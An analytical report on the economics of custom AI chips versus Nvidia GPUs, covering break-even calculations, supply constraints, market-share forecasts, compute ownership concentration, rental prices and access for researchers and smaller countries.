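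South Korea's plans have since grown. In October 2025, Nvidia said the government would deploy more than 50,000 GPUs. In August 2026, Nvidia announced sovereign projects "at gigawatt scale" with SK Telecom, Naver and the investment firm Brookfield. One gigawatt could power about 500,000 GB300s, not counting the power needed for cooling, which is ten times the government's target. If the projects reach that size, private companies would own most of the South Korean capacity described as sovereign.

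### Why other governments still buy American chips

China replaces Nvidia's chips because it can't get enough of them. A Chinese developer that loses access to GPUs will accept a slower Ascend chip that uses more power, since it may otherwise have no chip. South Korea and the Emirates can still get Nvidia's newest systems, so a domestic chip there would have to compete with them on cost and software.

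Few other countries have a designer that could supply tens of thousands of accelerators. Humain has agreements with AMD and Qualcomm, but both are American, like Nvidia. Nvidia's August results list a national AI project in Japan and 35 new supercomputers in Europe, all based on Nvidia technology. These governments want control over the data centers and the models, but so far they have accepted relying on foreign chips.

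They have also accepted the risk that US policy will change. Malaysia and Indonesia became subject to the new license requirement within three days of its announcement. Countries that can't get enough licenses could turn to Huawei, but it can't yet meet demand in China. If its production catches up, Southeast Asia may be the first place outside China where Huawei's Ascend chips compete seriously with Nvidia's.

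## When a custom chip replaces a GPU purchase

A custom chip pays off once the total savings across an order exceed the cost of designing the chip and writing its software. Google and Amazon order far more chips than they need to recover that cost, and Meta probably does too. Yet no large American buyer appears to have cut its spending on Nvidia's GPUs. Custom chips have mostly replaced extra GPUs that these companies would otherwise have bought as they grew.

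### The buyers compared

The table shows each buyer's computing capacity at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The last column shows how each buyer's GPU purchases have changed since 2024.

| Buyer | Capacity owned or rented | Control over software | Custom chip | Custom chips' share of its compute | GPU purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | High for its own models, low for cloud customers | TPU | about 75% | Rose |
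| Microsoft | up to about 3 million | High for Copilot, low for most of Azure | Maia | Very small | Rose |
| Meta | up to about 2 million | High | MTIA | Unknown, probably small | Rose |
| Amazon | about 2 million | High in Bedrock, low for other customers | Trainium | about 40% | Rose |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million, mostly rented | High | Jalapeno, from 2026 | None at the time | Rose, through cloud companies |
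| Anthropic | 1.2 million, rented | High | None of its own, but rents TPUs and Trainium | Probably most | Rose, through cloud companies |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Low | None | None | Rose |
| Typical enterprise | A few servers, if any | Often low | None | None that it owns | Probably rose |
| Chinese companies | No comparable figure | High at the large developers | Ascend, Kunlun and others | Unknown | Fell, because of government limits |

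Amazon's row is a rough estimate that adds 9% of Nvidia's installed computing capacity to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, each about two thirds as fast as an H100.

Epoch AI's shares imply that Google's purchases from Nvidia rose from about $9 billion in the year to January 2025 to $17 billion in the following year. Microsoft's rose from $24 billion to $39 billion and Meta's from $13 billion to $24 billion.

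Custom chips haven't visibly reduced Nvidia's share of the hyperscalers' budgets either. Capital expenditure at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta is on course to rise 82%, from about $400 billion in 2025 to about $727 billion in 2026. Nvidia's Hyperscale sales grew 86% year over year in the first three quarters of its fiscal 2027. That category includes other companies, so the match may be partly luck. But Daloopa found that Nvidia's data center revenue also stayed between 39% and 47% of five hyperscalers' capital expenditure over the eight quarters to the end of 2025, with no clear decline.

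Custom chips cost less than GPUs for the same work, so a company can add many of them without cutting its GPU budget much, especially when AI's share of total spending is rising.

### The break-even number

Suppose a buyer needs a certain amount of computing and can get it from $N$ custom chips. If one custom chip does the work of $r$ GPUs, the alternative is to buy $rN$ GPUs at a price $P$ each. The custom route costs $c$ per chip, plus a fixed cost $F$ for the design and $S$ for the software. The two cost the same when

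$$rNP = F + S + Nc$$

so the break-even number of custom chips is

$$N = \frac{F + S}{rP - c}$$

If design and software cost $1 billion in total, a GPU costs $40,000, a custom chip costs $14,000, and $r = 0.6$, then each custom chip replaces $24,000 worth of GPU and saves $10,000. The buyer therefore breaks even at 100,000 chips. A 25% cut in the GPU price, to $30,000, lowers the saving to $4,000 per chip and raises the break-even number to 250,000. If $rP$ is no higher than $c$, the custom chip doesn't pay off at any volume.

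The buyer has to recover most of the fixed cost again with each new generation. Meta plans a new MTIA chip about every six months, so if each generation needed 100,000 chips to break even, Meta would have to deploy about 200,000 a year. It had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA 300s by the spring of 2026, so it can probably reach that volume.

Daloopa estimates that designing an advanced AI chip costs $500 million or more, excluding software and the cost of starting production. Published estimates of software costs are much harder to find, and those costs depend on how many programs a company has to move to the new chip. CoreWeave has enough GPUs to pass the break-even point in the example, but it can't make its customers rewrite their code for a custom chip.

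Broadcom's sales forecast gives a rough figure for $c$. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that chief executive Hock Tan expects to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors in two years, and that he mentioned 30 gigawatts of capacity in the same answer. If the two figures describe the same chips, the chips cost about $11.7 billion per gigawatt. Custom accelerators made up 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue in its latest quarter, and most of the rest was networking. If that share holds, the accelerators cost $8.5 billion per gigawatt, or about $14,500 each if a chip needs 1.7 kilowatts, as Microsoft's Maia 300 does. A chip that needs 1 to 2 kilowatts would cost $8,500 to $17,000.

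The buyer may have to pay for memory separately, since Millward notes that Broadcom doesn't supply it. Google's TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes, which would cost about $4,300 at the price Epoch AI assumed for the B200, and probably more now. With memory, $c$ is closer to $19,000, and the break-even number in the $40,000 example doubles to 200,000.

### How much work one chip replaces

The value of $r$ depends on the task, and it can change the result more than any other input. Trainium3 has about half the peak 8-bit speed of a GB300 ($r = 0.52$), but at its best in the AgentX benchmark, it did 4% more work than a GB300 ($r = 1.04$).

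SemiAnalysis put the total cost of a Trainium3 at $1.05 per hour and a GB300 at $2.31. Total costs should include electricity as well as the hardware. If both chips run constantly for four years, and design and software again cost $1 billion, the results are:

| GPUs replaced by one Trainium3 | Saving per hour | Saving over four years | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (peak speed) | $0.15 | $5,300 | 189,000 chips |
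| 1.04 (best AgentX result) | $1.35 | $47,400 | 21,000 chips |

Amazon seems to be installing well over a million Trainium chips a year, so it passes either test easily.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, may do well too. Broadcom and OpenAI unveiled it in June 2026, and Broadcom began shipping it that summer. Tan said it runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU and performs about as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin on OpenAI's workloads. If it saves $20,000 for every $40,000 GPU it replaces, OpenAI would recover $1 billion after replacing 50,000 GPUs, which is about 1% of the custom chips it plans to deploy. But Tan's company sells the chip, and OpenAI hasn't published results from running it at scale.

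Delay is a bigger risk than low volume for a company of OpenAI's size. Suppose the custom chip in the first example arrives a year late, when Nvidia's newest GPU does twice as much work as the old one and costs $50,000. Each custom chip now replaces only 0.3 GPUs, worth $15,000, and saves $1,000. The break-even volume rises from 100,000 chips to a million. Delays are a realistic risk, since Microsoft's second Maia chip slipped by at least six months.

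Anthropic was exploring a chip of its own in April, according to a Reuters report cited by Daloopa, but it hadn't formally assembled a team or chosen a design. Anthropic already gets TPUs, so it should compare its own chip with a TPU instead of a GPU. If a TPU costs Google $14,000 and Google earns the 30% gross margin that Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak assumes, the TPU sells for $20,000. An equally good Anthropic chip with the same production cost would save $6,000, and Anthropic would need about 167,000 of them to recover $1 billion. It could probably use that many, but it would risk a failed design for a much smaller saving than OpenAI gets by leaving Nvidia.

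### Adding the cost of power

A slower chip needs more electricity for the same work unless it also uses less power. Let $e$ be the cost of supplying one kilowatt over the chip's life, and $w_G$ and $w_C$ the power that each GPU and custom chip needs. The break-even number becomes

$$N = \frac{F + S}{r(P + e\,w_G) - (c + e\,w_C)}$$

Suppose power and cooling cost $100 per kilowatt per month, or $4,800 per kilowatt over four years. This is half the price assumed earlier for an enterprise, because a hyperscaler runs its own large sites. A GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts and a Maia 300 about 1.7. The other values are the same as in the original example.

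| GPU price | GPUs replaced by one custom chip | Break-even without power | Break-even with power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0.6 | 100,000 | 132,000 |
| $30,000 | 0.6 | 250,000 | 625,000 |
| $40,000 | 1.2 | 29,000 | 27,000 |

The last row uses Microsoft's claim that Maia 300 does 40% more work per watt than leading GPU systems, which would make each chip equivalent to about 1.2 GB300s. The custom chip would then also save electricity.

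Power matters even more when a company can't get enough of it. A 100-megawatt site could run 50,000 GPUs or 59,000 custom chips. At $r = 0.6$, the custom chips would do the work of only 35,000 GPUs, so the company would save money on hardware but lose 30% of the site's possible output. With these power figures, a company that is short of electricity should prefer GPUs unless each custom chip does at least 85% as much work as a GPU.

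### Nvidia's room to cut prices

At a gross margin of about 75%, a $40,000 GPU costs Nvidia about $10,000 to make. The $14,000 custom chip in the example costs more than that and does less work, but it still saves the buyer money because Nvidia charges about four times its cost.

That margin also gives Nvidia plenty of room to cut its price. If the GPU price fell to $23,300, the custom chip would not pay off at any volume, and Nvidia would still have a gross margin of 57%.

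But price cuts would be expensive for Nvidia because it sells so much. Cutting the price of a GPU from $40,000 to $30,000 would reduce its gross profit per GPU by a third. The same 25% cut for Hyperscale customers alone would cost Nvidia about $15 billion a quarter at the October 2026 level of sales. Offering selective discounts or earlier delivery would make more sense.

There is no sign of broad price cuts. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026 (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), although it fell slightly from the previous quarter. Rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), probably upward. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told CIO Dive that enterprises shouldn't expect significant price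 drops for one to two years.

If Nvidia wants to stop a custom program, it should offer a discount early. Once a company has paid for the design and software, it can't get that money back, so it will keep ordering its own chip as long as $c$ is less than $rP$. Nvidia would then have to cut its price to $23,300 to win back the orders. Before the company commits, a smaller cut may be enough to make the program look unprofitable.

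A custom chip can also pay for itself without replacing any GPUs. If a company spends $20 billion a year with Nvidia and uses the threat of its own chip to get a 5% discount, it saves $1 billion in the first year.

### Broadcom and Marvell

Broadcom is the largest of the companies that help others design custom accelerators. Its customers include Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it supplies TPUs to Anthropic.

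*Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Broadcom's revenue rose 86% in a year to $29.59 billion in the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026. It attributes $16.7 billion to the semiconductor unit and $8.75 billion to the infrastructure business, which leaves about $4 billion unexplained. The $16.7 billion is therefore probably revenue from AI chips alone. If custom accelerators made up 73% of it, they brought in about $12 billion.

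Broadcom would have to average $44 billion a quarter to ship $350 billion in two years, more than two and a half times that AI revenue. It forecast total revenue of $34.8 billion for the next quarter, slightly less than analysts expected. Tan said Broadcom could ship "significantly more", but he was unsure whether customers would have data centers ready for the chips.

Broadcom plans to supply Google with tens of billions of dollars' worth of processors a year for several years. It also expects to start production shipments of a Meta chip for inference and recommendation. Millward reports that custom accelerators lower Broadcom's overall gross margin because they have lower margins than its other products. Broadcom's customers may therefore avoid much of Nvidia's markup without paying Broadcom an equally large one.

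Marvell, a smaller American company, does similar work. In December 2024 it announced a five-year agreement with Amazon that included custom AI products, and it has reportedly agreed to develop AI chips with Google. A company that can choose among Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek has some bargaining power over design fees, but switching partners midway through a chip generation would cause a long delay.

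### Custom chips need the same scarce parts

When Amazon builds a Trainium chip instead of buying a GPU, it still needs memory, advanced packaging and silicon from TSMC. If manufacturers can't make enough of these, a custom chip mainly changes who gets them. It adds to the world's computing capacity only if it gets more computing from the same parts or uses a supplier that Nvidia doesn't need.

High-bandwidth memory was the tightest limit in April 2026, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically, so a processor can read through thousands of connections at once. It costs several times as much per bit as ordinary memory. IDC found that customers had reserved most of the supply through 2026 and some into 2027, mainly for GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, but also for custom chips. In August, Nvidia said it expected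 memory shortages to last through January 2028, the end of its fiscal 2028, CIO Dive reported.

Some custom chips use this memory more efficiently. In its best AgentX result, Trainium3 did twice as much work per gigabyte as a GB300, because it has 144 gigabytes and the GB300 has 288. This won't hold for every custom chip, since the TPU 8i has as much memory as the GB300.

Packaging puts the processor and memory close together on a layer of fine wiring, which sits on a larger base called a substrate. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, and Nvidia uses it for Vera Rubin.

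Nvidia reserves much of this capacity in advance. In November 2026, it announced that the Taiwanese manufacturer Kinsus would expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production is due to start in the second half of 2027, and the full increase is planned for the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia also reached a substrate agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and is expanding packaging with Amkor and SPIL.

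Nvidia's supply commitments rose to $390 billion in the October quarter, according to Shilov and to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Nvidia's revenue and gross margin imply production costs of about $29 billion that quarter, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate. They will cover less time if sales keep growing quickly. In August, Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for fiscal 2028, and it has since raised that forecast.

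These commitments protect Nvidia from custom chips in a way that CUDA doesn't, because even a company with an excellent chip and its own software can't use a substrate line that Kinsus has dedicated to Nvidia. But if Nvidia's customers switched faster than expected, the commitments might still require it to pay for parts it no longer needed.

Other chip designers are reserving capacity too. Broadcom expects a Singapore facility to ease its substrate shortage somewhat in fiscal 2027, and Google has reportedly ordered packaging from Intel. If Nvidia wouldn't have used this capacity, the TPUs made with it add to the total supply of accelerators.

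Data centers may eventually become a tighter limit than chips. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), a Taiwanese market forecast, attributes a large backlog of North American data center projects to power shortages. When power is limited, the best chip is the one that does the most work per watt, which may be a GPU or a custom chip depending on the task.

### Custom chips' market share

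Custom chips' share of the market depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Custom chips' share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity in use or awaiting installation | about 25% | End of 2025 |
| AI servers shipped | 27.8% | Forecast for 2026 |
| Accelerator chips shipped | roughly 40–50% | Rough estimate for 2026 |
| Revenue, counting only Nvidia and Broadcom | about 14% | Mid-2026 quarter |

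The first figure combines Google's TPUs, equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, with Trainium chips equivalent to around 1 million, out of a world total of about 20 million. It excludes Chinese chips and those of Meta and Microsoft.

The server figure comes from the market research firm TrendForce. *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*, I-Connect007's repost of TrendForce's January forecast, puts the share of GPU servers at 69.7%, with a small remainder in neither group.

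Nvidia sold an estimated 7 million to 9 million GPUs in the four quarters to October 2026. This assumes that networking made up 16% of its $334 billion in data center revenue, as in the previous fiscal year, and that each GPU brought in $30,000 to $40,000. GF Securities expects 4.5 million TPUs in 2026. Amazon's pace in October suggests about 1.75 million Trainium chips a year, and Meta adds several hundred thousand of its own chips.

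The revenue share compares Broadcom's roughly $12 billion from custom accelerators with Nvidia's roughly $75 billion from chips and systems, in quarters that ended at nearly the same time. It leaves out Trainium, which Amazon doesn't sell, so custom chips' true share of spending is higher.

### Forecasts and how they differ

In March, TrendForce (2026) expected custom chips to be in nearly 40% of AI servers by 2030. DIGITIMES expects Google's TPUs alone to be in more than 40% of 4.65 million AI servers in 2027, a larger share than Nvidia's.

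DIGITIMES' forecast would mean at least 1.86 million TPU servers. With GF's forecast of 8.84 million TPUs in 2027, each server would hold fewer than five chips on average, which is plausible because Google has often used four TPUs per server. But a standard GPU server holds eight GPUs, so Google's share of servers can be larger than its share of chips. The two research firms may also disagree about which smaller machines count as AI servers.

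TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) forecasts revenue instead. Its total includes the CPUs used for AI as well as GPUs and custom accelerators.

| Forecast | Published | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | March 2026 | Servers with any custom AI chip | 27.8% of AI servers in 2026, nearly 40% by 2030 |
| DIGITIMES | November 2026 | Servers with Google's TPUs | Over 40% of AI servers in 2027 |
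| GF Securities | August 2026 | TPU chips | 8.84 million in 2027 |
| Daloopa | April 2026 | TPU chips | 10 million in 2027, over 35 million in 2028 |
| TechInsights | January 2026 | Revenue from AI processors and accelerators | $220 billion in 2025, over $500 billion by 2028 |

TechInsights' forecast already looks too low. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter that ends in January 2027. If data centers keep their 93% share of that revenue, Nvidia alone would be selling to them at a rate of more than $480 billion a year, though some of that is for networking.

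TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (October 2025) made a bolder prediction, that custom chip shipments would surpass GPU shipments in 2026 and gradually reduce Nvidia's market share from about 70%. The rough chip count above suggests that custom chip shipments probably fell slightly short of GPU shipments, unless Chinese chips made up the difference.

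The same forecast underestimated total demand. TrendForce predicted that AI server shipments would grow by more than 20% in 2026, then raised its forecast to over 28% in January (TrendForce, *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*, 2026) and to 31% in August (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026). Nvidia could therefore lose share of chip shipments and still more than double its data center revenue in a year, so investors who saw only the custom chip forecast would have badly misjudged its sales.

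Daloopa goes further and argues that by 2027, only enterprises and sovereign projects will be certain to run their large AI workloads on Nvidia hardware. That seems too strong, because Amazon has agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, and OpenAI's Ohio campus will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively.

### What custom chips do to ownership

Custom chips can make ownership of AI computing capacity more or less concentrated, depending on whether the hyperscalers keep the chips. At the end of 2025, five hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's capacity. The following example is based on assumptions and is not a forecast.

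Suppose the world adds new capacity equal to 1.5 times that stock, so the total becomes 2.5 times as large. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, this would take about nine months. Nvidia supplies two thirds of the new capacity, and hyperscalers get 56% of Nvidia's part. The rest comes from the hyperscalers' custom chips, of which they keep 90% and sell or lease the other 10%. Their new share is

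$$\frac{0.71 + 1.5\left(\frac{2}{3} \times 0.56 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.90\right)}{2.5} \approx 69\%$$

If they keep only half of the custom chips, their share falls to 61%. The next table adds a case in which Nvidia supplies only half of the new capacity.

| Custom chips that hyperscalers keep | Their share if Nvidia supplies two thirds | Their share if Nvidia supplies half |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 75% |
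| 90% | 69% | 72% |
| Half | 61% | 60% |

Replacing GPUs with custom chips concentrates ownership of AI accelerators if hyperscalers keep nearly all the custom chips, because other companies can buy GPUs but not those chips. If hyperscalers sell half of them, the switch has little effect on concentration, since hyperscalers already buy about half of Nvidia's output.

Hyperscalers probably keep closer to 90% of custom chips in 2026. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of that year's TPUs, and Amazon hadn't started selling Trainium. The hyperscalers' share should fall in 2027 and 2028 as Google sells more TPUs and OpenAI installs Jalapeno.

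Broadcom's plans suggest it could fall a long way. Its finance chief, Amie Thuener, said the company was working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, Millward reports. Tan mentioned 30 gigawatts for all of Broadcom's big AI customers, although the two figures may not cover the same period. If most of this capacity is built, hyperscalers could end up owning less than half of Broadcom's custom chips. Some of the rest would belong to investment firms and lenders that don't run models themselves.

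## What the pattern of ownership means for access to compute

A company that owns no accelerators can rent some or pay per token to use a finished model. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose for much of 2026, while the price of tokens plunged because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Concentrated ownership of chips therefore did little visible harm to firms that buy tokens. It matters more to organizations that need a block of GPUs for months, such as startups and university laboratories that train their own models.

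### Rental prices

Accelerator rents are hard to track because most large contracts are private. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* uses a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives rates from the trading platform Ornn. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) collects the prices that 75 cloud companies post.

| Price per GPU-hour | Earlier | Later |
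|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 |
| H100, Ornn's rate (정) | $2.69, early August 2026 | $3.28, September 7, 2026 |
| Newest GPUs, median posted price (Sarı) | $2.12, October 2024 | $5.45, November 2026 |

The last row exaggerates the increase, since the B200 and B300 were barely on the market in October 2024 and have since joined the group. The H100 is better evidence. It went on sale in 2022, and its rental price should have fallen as faster chips arrived, but it rose. Price measures for the same chip can still differ a lot. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

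Scarcity probably explains most of the rise in prices, because small sellers raised their prices too. *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that Nebius increased its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% on October 1.

The effect of concentration is easier to see in the price gap between sellers. Sarı found that hyperscalers' list prices in May 2026 were three to six times the lowest neocloud prices for the same GPU. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2025 that the big clouds had kept their rates largely unchanged while smaller rivals cut theirs. Amazon was a partial exception, cutting prices on some GPU servers by up to 45% that June. List prices overstate what large customers pay, and some of the gap reflects better networks and support. But a customer whose data and software are already in one cloud may pay the higher price because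 moving is expensive.

Small renters also paid more than large ones. Parekh reports that SpaceX asked $15 to $15.50 per hour for Blackwell GPUs in smaller clusters until late November, then cut the price to $10 to $12, about what Anthropic and Google already paid. Before the cut, small customers had been paying between 25% and 55% more than those two companies.

That premium disappeared when supply improved. Ornn's B300 rate fell 24% from its mid-October peak, and its H200 rate fell 16% from early November. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is now offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. B200 rents, however, were still 48% higher than in late August.

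### Waiting times and long contracts

For part of 2026, a small firm with enough money to rent accelerators could still find none available. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s early in the year, half of the providers it asked were sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. SemiAnalysis earns money partly by arranging rentals, so it benefits if buyers feel rushed, but its account fits what CoreWeave and Microsoft said about their own capacity.

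Sellers used the shortage to ask for longer contracts and more money upfront. Some startups agreed to terms of more than four years with prepayments above 20%. For 64 H100s at $2.35 an hour, a four-year contract would cost about $5.3 million, so a 20% prepayment would be over $1 million. Long commitments didn't always bring a discount. SiliconANGLE reported in April that some enterprises were paying more than the on-demand rate to secure GPUs for later.

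Those contracts look worse now. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to. This is bad for the startups but good for a university or small company that wants a few servers for a month. It's too early to tell how long the oversupply will last. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Supply should therefore keep growing quickly, but demand might too.

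### The owner's products come first

Microsoft has been fairly open about how it divides scarce chips. In October 2025, finance chief Amy Hood said the company would balance Azure's growth with the needs of its own applications and research, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft CEO speaks of global cloud factory as Azure stalls*. Microsoft expected shortages to last until at least June 2026, even though it planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% that fiscal year, Directions on Microsoft reported.

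Hood roughly quantified the tradeoff in January 2026, saying Azure would have grown by more than 40%, instead of the reported 39%, if Microsoft had given it all the GPUs installed in the previous two quarters. This small difference may understate the tradeoff, because "more than 40%" sets no upper limit and the estimate covers only chips installed in those six months.

Microsoft's capacity shortage affected new customers first. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Microsoft was restricting new Azure subscriptions in some of its main US regions, including Northern Virginia and Texas. Amazon also ran short of capacity for Bedrock. According to internal documents described by Business Insider that November, Epic Games moved a $10 million project to Google because Amazon couldn't provide enough capacity.

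Epic had $10 million to spend and could find another supplier, so Amazon lost the revenue. The risk of such losses gives any cloud company a reason not to favor its own products too much. This protects customers less when all the big clouds are short of capacity at once, and a customer with $10,000 to spend has little influence in any case.

### Renting from a competitor

The clearest example of a supplier cutting off a customer for competitive reasons is Anthropic's treatment of the coding tool Windsurf, although it involved access to models rather than chips. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting partners.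 Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity through other companies, but it had to limit its users' access in the meantime.

There is no comparable public case of a cloud company cutting off a major developer's access to chips to hurt it. Google and SpaceX both rent capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, because they want the money. Anthropic's agreement with Google runs until 2033, which makes its access much more secure than that of a startup with a monthly account. Its access through SpaceX is less secure, because SpaceX can end the contracts on 90 days' notice once an initial period runs out in early 2027.

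Avoiding the hyperscalers altogether is also harder than it looks. SemiAnalysis describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler rents capacity from a neocloud and then rents it to an AI laboratory. The laboratory therefore depends on a hyperscaler that doesn't own the chips. The arrangement lets the neocloud borrow against the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the profit.

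### Universities and smaller countries

Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources three or lower out of five, and only about 10% had access to H100s. The sample is small, and dissatisfied researchers may have been more likely to answer.

The same study tested what researchers could train on modest hardware. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. With better software settings, Khandelwal and colleagues could train it on four GPUs in 18 days, which is 72 GPU-days instead of 192. At $3.53 per GPU-hour, the advertised H100 price in October 2026, this would cost about $6,100. A university can therefore still do useful work on small models, but it can't repeat the training of a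 leading model, so outsiders have a harder time checking developers' claims about how such models learn.

National differences in access are larger. In 2025, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at Oxford University examined the data center locations and chips listed by nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe. The New York Times reported that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI, and that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of those centers. The method leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and most neoclouds, so some countries outside the 32 do have GPUs.

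A researcher in Kenya can rent a GPU in Ireland, and the extra delay hardly matters for training a model. But the rented GPU is a poor substitute for one in Nairobi in other respects, because she pays in foreign currency, depends on another country's export policy, and may not be allowed to send medical or government data abroad.

### Public computing programs

Governments have responded by giving researchers and small companies free or subsidized compute. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. It has no large machine of its own. Researchers apply for time on government supercomputers or for credits that companies donate. By late 2025 it had supported more than 600 projects.

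Nvidia's contribution included $24 million worth of computing. At $3 per GPU-hour, that buys 8 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 900 GPUs for a year. SpaceX's two Colossus sites, which had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could provide 8 million H100-hours in under 15 hours.

Other programs are larger, although the EU's gigafactories were still only a plan in January 2026:

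| Program | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | Running since July 2025 |
| JUPITER, Germany, part-funded by the EU | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | Inaugurated September 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | about 38,000 GPUs and other accelerators from private providers | Announced total, late 2025 |
| EU AI gigafactories | up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | None selected by January 2026 |

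The GPU in a GH200 is from the same generation as the H100 and has the same peak speed, so JUPITER has about 4% of the capacity that Colossus had at the end of 2025. JUPITER also has to serve climate scientists and physicists.

The gigafactories would be much closer to commercial size. The European Commission announced them in February 2025 with €20 billion of planned funding, partly from private investors. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites. Five sites with 100,000 recent Blackwell GPUs each would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic used in December 2025. But if the world's capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, those five sites would make up only about 2% of the total at the end of 2026, and they can't open by then.

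India's approach may help small users more per dollar. Instead of building data centers, the government pays part of the rent on GPUs that private companies own, so approved startups and universities pay an average of about 65 rupees per hour, or less than a dollar. The program can expand quickly, but the government gets no hardware and has to keep subsidizing market rents.

### Whether custom chips widen access

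Google has for years given some researchers free time on its custom chips, called TPUs, through its TPU Research Cloud. The volunteer group EleutherAI used the program in 2021 to train GPT-J, then one of the largest openly available language models. But the researchers had to write software for the TPU, and only Google could offer them more TPU time.

Custom chips usually tie customers to one cloud provider. A startup that tunes its code for Trainium can rent the chip only from Amazon, at least until late 2027. If Amazon raises the price, the startup has to pay it or rewrite its code. A startup with code for Nvidia's GPUs can rent them from dozens of companies, although Nvidia supplies them all.

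Once Blackstone's venture and Oracle offer TPUs in 2027, a customer could leave Google's cloud without rewriting its software. Google would still supply the chips and compilers, so TPU users would be in much the same position as GPU users, able to rent from several companies but dependent on one chip designer.

So far, though, Oracle and Google appear to be aiming at very large customers. The investment bank Evercore expects sales to outside customers of $75 billion in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028, EconoTimes reports. Very little of that needs to come from small buyers, such as firms that want eight chips. A better sign of wider access would be Oracle or the Blackstone venture posting hourly prices for small TPU slices that differ from Google's prices.

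Small firms may gain indirectly. Every TPU or Trainium chip that Anthropic uses can free a GPU, and a startup could then rent an older GPU and run its existing software on it. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is returning may be an early example, although it hasn't said why it no longer wants them.

### Competition inquiries

Competition authorities have looked at both the cloud market and the clouds' investments in model developers, but they have ordered few changes.

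In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The investors also got rights such as a share of revenue, some exclusivity and access to sensitive technical information. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other startups to get compute, but they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Microsoft replied that its partnership had created one of the world's most successful AI startups and encouraged others to invest.

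OpenAI and Anthropic now each use several clouds, which weakens part of the FTC staff's concern. The agency's separate investigation of Microsoft is broader. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the FTC was demanding information from competitors about Microsoft's software licensing, cloud and AI products.

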